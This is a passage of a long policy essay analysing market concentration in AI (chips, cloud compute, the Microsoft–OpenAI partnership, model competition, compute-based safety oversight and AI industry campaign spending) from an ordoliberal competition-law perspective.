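Korinek and Vipra attribute the industry's tendency towards concentration to its cost structure. A lab pays a large fixed cost to train a model and a smaller one to adapt it to each use, but relatively little to answer each question. The fixed cost per customer therefore falls as the lab gains customers. They cite estimates that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost 130 million dollars in 2023 and that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Chip design has a similar cost structure, with years of engineering before the first sale.

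A standard textbook model relates the fixed cost to the number of firms. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product to customers who buy more as the price falls, along the straight line p = a − bQ, where p is the price and Q is total output. Each unit costs c to produce, and each firm chooses its output by taking the others' output as given. Every firm then earns

M ÷ (n + 1)², where M = (a − c)² ÷ b

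before paying its fixed cost, F. M stands for the size of the market. New firms keep entering as long as they can cover F, so the number of firms settles at

n = √(M ÷ F) − 1

or the whole number just below it.

| Market size (M) | Fixed cost (F) | Firms that survive | Earnings of each before the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

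If the fixed cost rises from 1 to 4 and the market stays the same size, only four of the nine firms survive, and at a fixed cost of 25 only one does. But if the market grows to 400 while the fixed cost rises to 4, there is still room for nine, because the number of firms depends only on the ratio of market size to fixed cost. Rising training costs therefore push the market toward monopoly only if demand doesn't keep pace. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will rise faster.

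The model also implies that costs cannot outgrow the market indefinitely. If F starts at 1 and triples every year in a market of 100, the number of firms falls from nine to four and then to two. After three years F is 27, and no firm enters, because even a monopolist would earn only 25. Korinek and Vipra therefore expect the growth of training costs to slow at some point, since no sector can grow faster than the economy forever.

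Fewer firms mean higher prices. In this model the margin over unit cost is (a − c) ÷ (n + 1), so it doubles when nine firms become four. But more firms also duplicate each other's spending. With M at 100 and F at 4, the four surviving firms pay 16 in fixed costs, where two would pay 8. Buyers and sellers together gain 32 with four firms and about 36 with two, but buyers' own gains are 32 with four firms and about 22 with two. An ordoliberal would accept the loss of about 4 in total gains to have four independent firms. An economist who counts only consumers' gains would also prefer four, because buyers gain more. Those who add up everyone's gains, regardless of who receives them, would prefer two.

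The assumption that all firms are equal is the model's weakest point. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models uses them to build the next ones sooner and pulls further ahead. This has begun to happen. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. So far, though, several labs have stayed close to one another. Küsters and Kullas found more competition among models in early 2026 than they had expected two years before, but their concern about computing power had not eased.

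### Eucken on technology and concentration

Marxists and many industrialists of Eucken's day agreed that modern machinery made monopoly inevitable. Eucken replied in "Technik, Konzentration und Ordnung der Wirtschaft" (Technology, Concentration and the Order of the Economy), which *ORDO* published in 1950. *The Algorithmic Hand*, a paper from cep, the think tank for which Küsters and Kullas also wrote, cites Eucken's essay and Böhm's essay on private power.

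Eucken thought his opponents confused the factory with the company. Technology might favour a large plant, but the great industrial concerns owned many plants, and company law, patents and tariffs had encouraged firms to combine. He also believed that technology often increased competition. Better transport exposed local monopolists to distant rivals. New materials replaced old ones, and more adaptable machinery made it easier for firms to move into other trades.

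Much of this carries over to compute. Renting chips over the internet does what cheap transport did, and Küsters and Kullas acknowledge that it has given frontier computing to organisations that could not have bought the hardware. TPUs are a substitute for GPUs, and better algorithms are a substitute for both. The cost of answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Eucken's point about adaptable equipment applies less well here, because CUDA ties developers' skills and code to one supplier.

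Eucken's distinction between factory and company also helps here. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and TSMC makes most of its processors in Taiwan. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, so technology probably forces more concentration in chipmaking than Eucken would have expected. But that explains TSMC's position better than Nvidia's. Nvidia designed good chips and invested in AI software years before its rivals, which is competition on the merits. The licence clause against decompiling looks more like prevention competition.

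A general rule can deal with such a clause. Since 1991, the EU's software directive has allowed people to decompile programs when this is necessary to make other programs work with them, and it voids contract terms that say otherwise. Lawyers could dispute how far the directive applies to CUDA, but the approach is order policy of the kind Eucken wanted, since no official has to decide how large Nvidia should be.

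*Wenn die KI-Konzerne nach Regeln rufen* (2026), in the newsletter Think Ordo!, recalls an earlier post that similarly treated AI as a question of order policy. That post was about the rights to control data, compute and the access points through which AI reaches everyday life. These rights are a better starting point than market shares, because a company may control one of the three and depend on others for the rest.

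### The as-if price of a scarce chip

Eucken reserved the as-if rule for monopolies that no general rule can prevent. Germany has had mixed results with it. In 1974 the Federal Cartel Office ordered Hoffmann-La Roche to cut the prices of the tranquillisers Valium and Librium by 40 and 35 per cent, based on the prices of a much smaller Dutch seller. After six years of litigation the Federal Court of Justice set the order aside because it found the comparison too unreliable. Germany has had more success with electricity networks, because there are hundreds of them and the regulator can compare one local network's spending with that of similar ones.

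Nvidia has no such peers, and the chip shortage makes the calculation even harder. Suppose the factories can deliver 100 chips this year at a cost of 10 each, and buyers would take 300 at that price. Even if ten competing sellers shared the 100 chips, the price would rise until buyers wanted only 100, say at 40. That would be the as-if price, so a profit of 30 on each chip would be no sign of monopoly. It would be one if Nvidia could have ordered 200 chips but ordered only 100 to keep the price up. To tell these cases apart, a monopoly office would have to know what buyers were willing to pay and how much capacity TSMC could have offered.

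If an office ignored this and set the price at 10, there would be 300 orders for 100 chips, and somebody would have to choose which customers to serve. If Nvidia chose, it would lose profit but gain power over its customers, while every lab would lobby the office if the choice were left to it.

Officials need much less information to enforce a duty to treat similar customers alike. Korinek and Vipra draw on American utility law, which forbids unreasonable differences in price and service, and suggest a similar rule for access to models. Applied to chips, it would let an official compare Nvidia's contracts without imagining a competitive market. Germany's expert commission on competition and AI, the Expertenkommission „Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz“, asked for non-discriminatory access to computing capacity in its final report. Such a rule would not lower prices, and companies could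 still dispute which customers are similar. But it would stop a supplier from punishing customers who also buy from its rivals, which was the kind of private power Böhm objected to most.

### Inquiries into Nvidia

Competition authorities have examined Nvidia repeatedly, with few results. French officials searched its offices in September 2023, and in 2024 the French authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Korinek and Vipra report that the US Justice Department looked into Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of their GPUs. The department was reportedly concerned about CUDA and how Nvidia allocated its chips. The European Commission thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, but cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024 because customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software.

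The Chinese regulator went furthest, announcing in September 2025 a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct. No authority had fined Nvidia over its AI chips by the end of 2025.

That December, Nvidia agreed to license the technology of Groq, a start-up that made rival chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff. The reported price was 20 billion dollars. Groq remained a separate company, so the deal was not an ordinary merger. Under *Continental Can*, the deal could still be an abuse of dominance if it left only rivals that depend on Nvidia. This deal does not come close to that, since Google, Amazon and AMD remain. A series of such deals might, and an authority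 that looks only at formal takeovers would miss them.

Küsters and Kullas argue that inquiries lasting three to five years no longer suit an industry in which competitive positions can reverse several times during one case. They want the Commission to assess AI markets every month, partly by automated means, and to review major partnerships on a fast track. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, agree that action is urgent, because keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. But continual contact between officials and companies has its own risks, as the Digital Markets Act shows. Monthly assessments would be safer if the Commission published the results.

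### The case for leaving Nvidia alone

Believers in dynamic competition see the same delays as a reason for regulators to be patient, because competition still removes power, only more slowly than regulators would like. When the courts finished with Intel's rebates in October 2024, 15 years after the fine, Intel no longer needed much restraining. Nvidia had overtaken it with a different kind of chip, without any official planning it, and replaced it in the Dow Jones share index two weeks later. Avenir Suisse, which otherwise admires Eucken, recommends following the economist Joseph Schumpeter on technology companies and AI. Schumpeter saw economic history as a series of temporary monopolies, each ended by somebody's new idea.

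Nvidia's high profits also encourage competition, because a cloud company has a strong reason to design its own chips when more than half of what it spends on chips is profit for its supplier. If a monopoly office had capped Nvidia's prices in 2023, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have had less to gain from their chip projects, and investors would have had less reason to back start-ups. Korinek and Vipra add that a company that makes both chips and models does not pay a supplier's profit margin on the chips, which can lower prices for users.

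Google's position creates a difficulty for Stucke and Ezrachi, who say that in a competitive supply chain each layer would have many firms and no firm would work on several layers. Google works on all of them and is Nvidia's most serious rival. A rule that kept companies to one layer would protect customers from suppliers that also compete with them, but it would remove the strongest check on Nvidia's layer, which is the most concentrated. The early ordoliberals, who favoured breaking up large concerns, would face the same choice.

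The dynamic argument is convincing for Nvidia's chips, because capable firms have entered that market. It is weaker for the cloud, because the new chips belong largely to the three companies that already lead there. Nvidia could therefore lose much of its market without any increase in the number of firms that control compute.

### Public compute and smaller alternatives

The economist Cecilia Rikap argues in *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (Green European Journal, 2026) that attention to Nvidia distracts from the broader power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She says Nvidia holds a chokepoint in one market, while the three cloud companies hold several and also have a view over the many organisations that work through their clouds, which she calls a panopticon. She compares the cloud to a supermarket where customers rent software, data and models without getting access to the code. Nvidia's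 chips also end up in these clouds, and she sees its investment in independent data centres as an attempt to depend less on the three companies.

*Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), by Rikap and four colleagues, proposed that international public bodies should provide computing infrastructure and that new public institutions should govern basic AI models as common property. The free-entry model gives these proposals some support. If the fixed cost leaves room for only one firm, competition law cannot create a second, so the remaining question is who should own the first. Public ownership would make that firm accountable to voters, at least in principle, instead of shareholders.

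Governments have started to fund computing power on a modest scale. The United States has a programme that gives university researchers access to compute, and in 2025 the European Commission announced a fund of 20 billion euros for large AI data centres, about a tenth of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. Public money also doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia. Küsters and Kullas list national deals for its latest chips, including 260,000 for South Korea and 120,000 for the United Kingdom.

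An ordoliberal's main objection to the state owning most of the compute comes from the Freiburg memorandum of 1943. Officials would decide which labs could train models, and a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on AI would depend on the government's machines. The objection is much weaker against a public supplier that competes with private ones. If it rented out capacity under published rules, small labs and universities would have another source of compute.

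Küsters would rather make large-scale compute less necessary. In his interview with the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, he proposes treating open-source software as basic infrastructure, and points to the International Criminal Court's move away from Microsoft's office programs. He also wants money and legal freedom for towns and smaller firms to try out shared AI systems, and public purchasing that favours open standards over the lowest price. This could help many users who need only a modest model, but not a lab that wants to train a frontier model. His suggestion that the state act as "anchor customer" for chosen products is also close to process policy. A requirement that all public software use open standards would be easier to defend against lobbyists.

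### Compute and safety

The concentration that worries ordoliberals is useful to people who want governments to oversee AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can do this through computing power. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to them, the amount of computation is measurable, and few companies supply the hardware. The EU's AI Act already uses the amount of computation as a test. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

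Regulating AI through computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on compute to train the model on which it built its R1 system. Once a dangerous ability can be developed that cheaply, regulators will not be able to find everyone who has it by counting chips. Chip counts are more useful for identifying who is working at the frontier, where new risks are likely to appear first.

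More generally, Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may push developers to cut corners on safety, and they accept that preventing greater harm may at some point have to take priority over keeping the market competitive. In the free-entry model, firms enter until none has any profit left after its fixed cost. With M at 100 and F at 4, this happens at four firms. With only two firms, each would have about 7 left over that it could spend on safety, but nothing in the model makes it do so, and each would still gain by getting ahead of the other.

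Safety rules also affect the number of firms. Think Ordo! observes that a large company can spread the cost of an elaborate test over millions of customers, while the same cost may keep a newcomer out. If a test adds 1 to a fixed cost of 4, the market of 100 supports three firms instead of four. A test that works may well justify having one fewer firm, and Think Ordo! suggests reducing the cost for small providers by letting them use outside experts instead of maintaining a large safety department.

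Relying on a few suppliers for oversight is risky, as the history of the German cartels shows. The Ruhr coal syndicate's sales office was convenient for the mine owners and then for the officials who took over the industry. Three cloud companies and one chip designer would be just as convenient for a government that wanted to cut off a critic's access to AI, and Washington already uses export controls on chips against foreign rivals. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed controls on compute could centralise power.

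Oversight does not require such concentrated ownership, however. Thousands of banks keep records of their customers and report suspicious payments under the same rules, and a law could likewise require every data centre above a certain size to record who trains large models there. These sites use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, however many companies own them. The argument is weaker for chips, because a government can track shipments from one designer more easily than from twenty.

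## Microsoft and OpenAI: influence through contracts and minority stakes

A lab that cannot build its own data centres must get computing power from a company that can, and the large cloud companies have often invested in the labs they supply. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best-documented example. Microsoft has never owned a majority of OpenAI or appointed a director to its board. Yet for more than five years OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft had the right to use nearly everything OpenAI developed. Competition authorities in Germany, the EU, Britain and the United States all looked into the partnership, and none blocked it.

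### The terms from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money, with the non-profit in control and a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars that July, added more in 2021, and put in another 10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives the most detailed public account of its contracts with OpenAI in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), although the CMA removed many passages at the companies' request.

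The conditions attached to Microsoft's investment mattered more than its shares. OpenAI had to buy its compute from Microsoft and run its products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which let it build the models into Bing, Windows and Office. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most work as well as people. Microsoft had little formal say in running OpenAI, because its voting rights served only to protect its investment.

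The companies have since rewritten the terms several times. The API in the table is the interface other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Where OpenAI could get compute | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1 billion dollars | Microsoft only | Microsoft alone may sell the results |
| January 2023 | 10 billion more | Microsoft only | Exclusive licence, except for AGI; OpenAI may sell too |
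| January 2025 | Over 13 billion in total | Others, if Microsoft declines to supply; API on Azure only | Unchanged |
| October 2025 | About 27 per cent of the company | Any supplier; API on Azure only | Licence to 2032, exclusive until AGI |
| April 2026 | Still a major shareholder | Any supplier, for all products | Licence to 2032, no longer exclusive |

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) valued its share at about 135 billion dollars, roughly ten times what it had invested, and OpenAI promised to buy another 250 billion dollars' worth of Azure services. The new agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, so the old one must have restricted it from doing so. Without that restriction, the two companies might have competed to build the most capable systems. Of all the terms,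 the restriction comes closest to the agreements between competitors that Böhm wanted to ban.

Microsoft (2026) announced the end of exclusivity the following April, though OpenAI's products will normally still appear first on Azure. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* puts the share at 20 per cent. In February Amazon had agreed to invest up to 50 billion dollars in OpenAI, and the new terms removed the risk that Microsoft would sue OpenAI over that deal. OpenAI's head of sales complained in April that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers.

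By then Microsoft needed OpenAI too. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft 10 billion dollars in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue was around 70 per cent (Corden 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). As such a large customer, OpenAI can ask Microsoft for better terms.

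### Leverage without ownership

The CMA concluded that Microsoft's control of compute gave it a high degree of influence over OpenAI. OpenAI quickly needed more computing power and could not get it elsewhere. The Azure requirement also made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a joint project with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The project did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead. Microsoft seems not to have objected to a deal with Apple, which wanted ChatGPT features on its devices.

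OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 it changed its account and listed five critical inputs over which Microsoft had leverage. OpenAI was preparing to restructure at the time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence on Microsoft. But the CMA also relied on internal documents from both companies, which makes the later account more believable.

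The best-known test of Microsoft's influence began on 17 November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Two days later it announced that it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board brought him back and resigned, and Microsoft offered all of them jobs. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

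The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events, but thought Altman might not have returned without its support. The staff organised the petition themselves, and many had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, so the board was not under pressure from Microsoft alone. The non-profit controlled OpenAI so that the public mission would come before profit, but that control failed within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but Microsoft had the compute and a licence to the models, and could hire OpenAI's staff. The episode is the best evidence in this case that private power can weaken a check meant partly for safety, even though the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft.

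### How four authorities read the partnership

Each authority asked a different question.

| Authority | Question | Answer | Why it took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Federal Cartel Office, November 2023 | Does Microsoft have material competitive influence over OpenAI? | Yes, since 2019 or at the latest 2021 | OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time |
| European Commission, 2024 | Has Microsoft gained lasting control? | No | EU merger law does not cover weaker influence |
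| UK CMA, March 2025 | Has Microsoft moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it? | No, though its influence is strong | The deadline for reviewing the original influence had passed |
| US Federal Trade Commission, January 2025 | What do the partnerships contain? | A description of the terms | The study did not assess whether they were legal |

German law has the widest test, under which material competitive influence is enough for a merger, even without control, as the Bundeskartellamt (Federal Cartel Office) explains in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*. But if the target has little turnover, the office can review a deal only when the price is high and the target has substantial operations in Germany. OpenAI's operations there were not substantial until 2023. The office decided that the 2023 investment had not deepened Microsoft's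 influence, so there was nothing new to review.

The British authority, the CMA, had the same difficulty. UK law recognises material influence, control in practice and full legal control, and an authority can review a move from one level to the next. The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. The CMA did not investigate then because OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. Since the law allows only four months for a review, by 2023 the CMA would have had a case only if Microsoft had moved to control in practice. It opened its inquiry after Altman's return and took 15 months. Its decision gave particular weight to the January 2025 changes, which had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's compute.

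The European Commission applied the narrowest of the three merger tests. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis, but added that "the story is not over", according to The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*. She wanted to know whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competitors. AP quoted her warning that partnerships must not become "a disguise" for a controlling influence. A Commission speech reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024) was more favourable, describing such deals as pro-competitive in principle because they give developers the components they need.

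*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It draws on information that the FTC ordered the companies to provide. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company could see its partner lab's weekly revenue, although the cloud companies also develop their own models. This resembles the English clause in *Hoffmann-La Roche*, which told Roche what its rivals were charging. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model on its own service before the partner's cloud had it.

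The labs also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in a lab that must spend 8 of it on renting the company's servers, which cost 5 to provide. The cloud company pays out 10, gets 8 back and spends 5, so a stake worth 10 costs it 7. An investor without data centres pays the full 10. This helps explain why cloud companies became such large investors in AI labs. The advantage disappears if the cloud company could have rented the servers to someone else for 8, which is likely while chips are scarce.

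American law could have reached further than European law, because the Clayton Act of 1914 covers buying any part of a company's shares if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23 per cent of General Motors, and found that the shares had helped du Pont win orders for paint and fabrics that it had not earned on merit alone. Microsoft was also a supplier with a minority stake in a large customer, but the FTC's staff did not test its partnership with OpenAI against the Clayton Act. Ferguson (2025) dissented from part of the staff's report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, a few days before he became the FTC's chairman. Küsters and Kullas describe a wider FTC investigation of Microsoft, which includes whether it cut back its own AI research after partnering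 with OpenAI.

### Freedom of contract against itself

Eucken warned in his *Grundsätze* that people can use freedom of contract to abolish freedom of contract. He was thinking mainly of cartels, and the warning applies less clearly to OpenAI, which freely chose Microsoft in 2019 when several companies could have supplied it. Anyone who signs a long contract gives up some later choices, as a tenant does with a ten-year lease.

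Unlike most leases, OpenAI's promise came to matter a great deal to outsiders. The clause was harmless in 2019, but by 2023, after ChatGPT, many businesses wanted OpenAI's models and could get them only from OpenAI or Microsoft, both of which ran them on Azure. Amazon and Google could not offer them to their cloud customers.

An ordoliberal merger rule would therefore have to cover timing as well as influence. It could use the German test and let the authority review a deal again once the target has become important. Under such a rule, the 2023 investment would have come under review when OpenAI was already the leading lab. An authority could have allowed the money and refused the exclusive terms, which is close to what the companies agreed in 2026.

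Even a wide definition of a merger does not guarantee that an authority can review a deal. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, and obtained rights to its technology. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), this amounted to a de facto takeover, and the price exceeded the threshold of 400 million euros. The Bundeskartellamt still had to drop the case because Pi had too few German users.

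The best defence of the partnership is that it created competition. In 2019 Google had its own chips, data centres and research labs, and OpenAI could not have challenged it without outside money and servers. An investor who feared that an authority might reopen the deal years later would have paid less or stayed away. Eucken wanted rules to change seldom so that people could plan. This defence is convincing for the first investment but weaker for the exclusivity that Microsoft kept in 2023, when OpenAI had the most talked-about product in the industry and could have attracted other investors, as it did a year later.

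A general limit on the length of exclusive contracts would cause less uncertainty than repeated reviews. EU law already has a similar rule. It exempts most supply agreements from the ban on restrictive agreements if neither side has more than 30 per cent of its market, but the exemption does not cover a promise to buy nearly everything from one supplier for more than five years. The 2023 contract had a term of about eight years. Promises longer than five years can still be lawful, and no authority has ruled on this one. A general limit would fit the ordoliberal preference for general rules over negotiations with one firm.

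### The stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI employees, took investment from two competing cloud companies. In January 2025, the FTC put Amazon's investment at 8 billion dollars and Google's at 2.55 billion, reportedly in non-voting shares. Anthropic had promised to spend at least 4 billion on Amazon's cloud and 3 billion on Google's. The CMA decided in 2024 that it could not review either partnership.

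By Böhm's standard, Anthropic was in a better position than OpenAI because it could threaten to move work from one supplier to the other. OpenAI has since reached a similar position. Each lab now depends less on any one company, but some of the same companies invest in both. Amazon has agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. An investor with shares in two competing labs gains less when one takes customers from the other.

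### Competition between models

So far, leading AI models have not stayed in front and prices have fallen, the opposite of what we would expect if a few companies were gaining lasting power over AI models. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period.

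The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best benchmark performance available at each API price. Over three years, the number of developers on it rose from two to eight, and a developer stays on it for only a few months.

This frontier includes the best models at lower prices as well as the most capable models. Suppose model A scores 90 and costs 10, and model B scores 85 and costs 2. Both are on the frontier because nothing better is available at either price. If a new model scores 86 and costs 1, it replaces B, while A stays on the frontier. The frontier can therefore change every few months as cheap models replace one another, even if one lab has the most capable model throughout. The lead in capability has in fact passed from one lab to another several times, but the OECD's figure alone does not prove this.

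The frontier also does not show what customers buy, and the OECD admits that data on market shares are hard to get. It cites *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which uses records of API use from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading models and developers changed often and that no model led in every kind of use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability. These data are better than benchmark scores, but they leave out people who use ChatGPT through its own app, where habits probably matter more.

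Küsters and Kullas changed their minds because of evidence like this. In March 2024 they described models as a "winner-takes-most" market, with GPT-4 far ahead. Two years later they found several labs competing in different areas, and reported that Anthropic had 42 per cent of the market for code generation against OpenAI's 21. They still warn that the improvement may not last, because the cost of the next generation of models could reduce the number of competitors again. Their change of mind is strong evidence against the simplest version of the concentration thesis.

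### Open-weight models as a check on power

An open-weight model limits private power directly. A customer who has downloaded it can run it on any suitable machine, and the developer cannot raise the price or cut the customer off. Customers who stay with a closed model also benefit, because its supplier knows they could leave.

How well this works depends on how good the open models are. Küsters and Kullas cite figures showing that the gap between open and closed models on some benchmarks narrowed from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent within a year. With a gap that small, an open model is good enough for many users, but a customer who needs the best model still has only a few suppliers.

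Customers also switch less than one would expect from the prices. Küsters and Kullas report a study by Nagle and Yue, who found that closed models handled 80 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter although they cost six times as much on average. Many users chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimate that users could have saved 24.8 billion dollars in 2025. Some may have had good reasons that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or legal protection. But OpenRouter, which handles only about 1 per cent of the world's model traffic, exists to make switching easy, so customers elsewhere probably switch even less.

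The check also depends on companies that choose to publish their weights and can stop doing so with the next model. It creates safety risks too, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

### Whether turnover disperses power

By ordoliberal standards, the market mostly works for a business that buys access to models. The business can choose among several good suppliers, so no lab can dictate its terms, and no official had to bring this about. The history of the partnership also supports the argument for dynamic competition. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights because OpenAI had grown, other investors wanted a share, and rival cloud providers wanted OpenAI's business. The CMA's inquiry may have added some pressure, but no authority ordered the change. However, the change took seven years, and OpenAI could bargain for it only because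 it had become one of the most valuable private companies in the world. A small lab with the same contract would probably still be bound by it.

Turnover among models does much less to disperse power over compute. The leading labs change places, but they rent servers from largely the same companies, which earn money whichever lab is ahead. Amazon has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, supplies both with compute and develops its own models. The OECD expects the risks from concentration in chips and cloud services to grow, even as competition among models continues.

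Turnover among leading labs can also make safety harder. If a lead lasts only a few months, a lab that spends three months on extra tests may lose most of the benefit of being ahead. The ordoliberals expected such pressures to be handled by rules that bind every competitor, an approach that depends heavily on the legislature that writes them. A lab that falls from first to third still has its money and lobbyists, and labs that compete fiercely for customers may want the same things from lawmakers.

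## Campaign money and persuasive chatbots

In the 2026 US midterm elections, people close to OpenAI funded a campaign against state AI laws, while Anthropic funded one for stricter rules. Eucken expected economic power to turn into political power, and the midterms were the first general election to test that idea with large sums of AI money. Labs could also gain influence in a way Eucken could not have foreseen, through the chatbots that millions of voters use every day.

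### The campaign groups

Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. Spending on candidates was much lower, at $72.3 million according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) and $79 million across 68 seats in Congress according to another tracker. Gage sorts the spenders into three camps.

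| Group | Main donors | What it wants | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
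| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Less industry control over AI, and candidates who are afraid to take its money | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Groups that wanted more regulation spent 44.4 million dollars, and the industry's side spent 27.9 million. Leading the Future, whose donors include the president of one of the companies already on top, argues that regulation protects those companies, a worry ordoliberals share.

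The most expensive race was the June primary for a Democratic seat in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than 8.1 million dollars opposing him and Public First spent about 15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give the industry an ally.

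In November, Leading the Future spent 4.8 million dollars supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the group's other general-election money went to safe seats, and it had over 20 million dollars left at the end.

Spending on safe seats makes a group look more successful than it is. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Still, a donation to a certain winner may earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on the next bill. The AI groups sought support from both parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one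 advertisement praising a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

### What the money bought

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's groups fell flat and the pro-safety groups won big. He is right about the industry's groups, but the pro-safety groups' success needs some qualification, because Public First lost its most expensive race and its results in November followed party lines. All four Democrats whom Gage names as backed by Public First won, but only one of the five Republicans did. The donors and the cause were the same in both parties, so the Democratic landslide explains these results better than the money does. Nearly all the candidates whom the third camp opposed were Republicans too.

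Hashim also thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living. The clearest result came from local ballots on data centres, where voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases. Hashim now expects Congress to pass a strong law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, partly because members will fear the industry's money less. President Trump would still have to sign it.

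The elections are good evidence against the simple claim that AI money buys policy, but weaker evidence that it has no influence. A lawmaker who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and election results would not show that. The sums were also small for the industry. Nvidia earns 72 million dollars in about two and a half hours, so companies that expect a law to cost them billions can afford to lose several elections. Leading the Future has said it is committed to a "multi-cycle effort".

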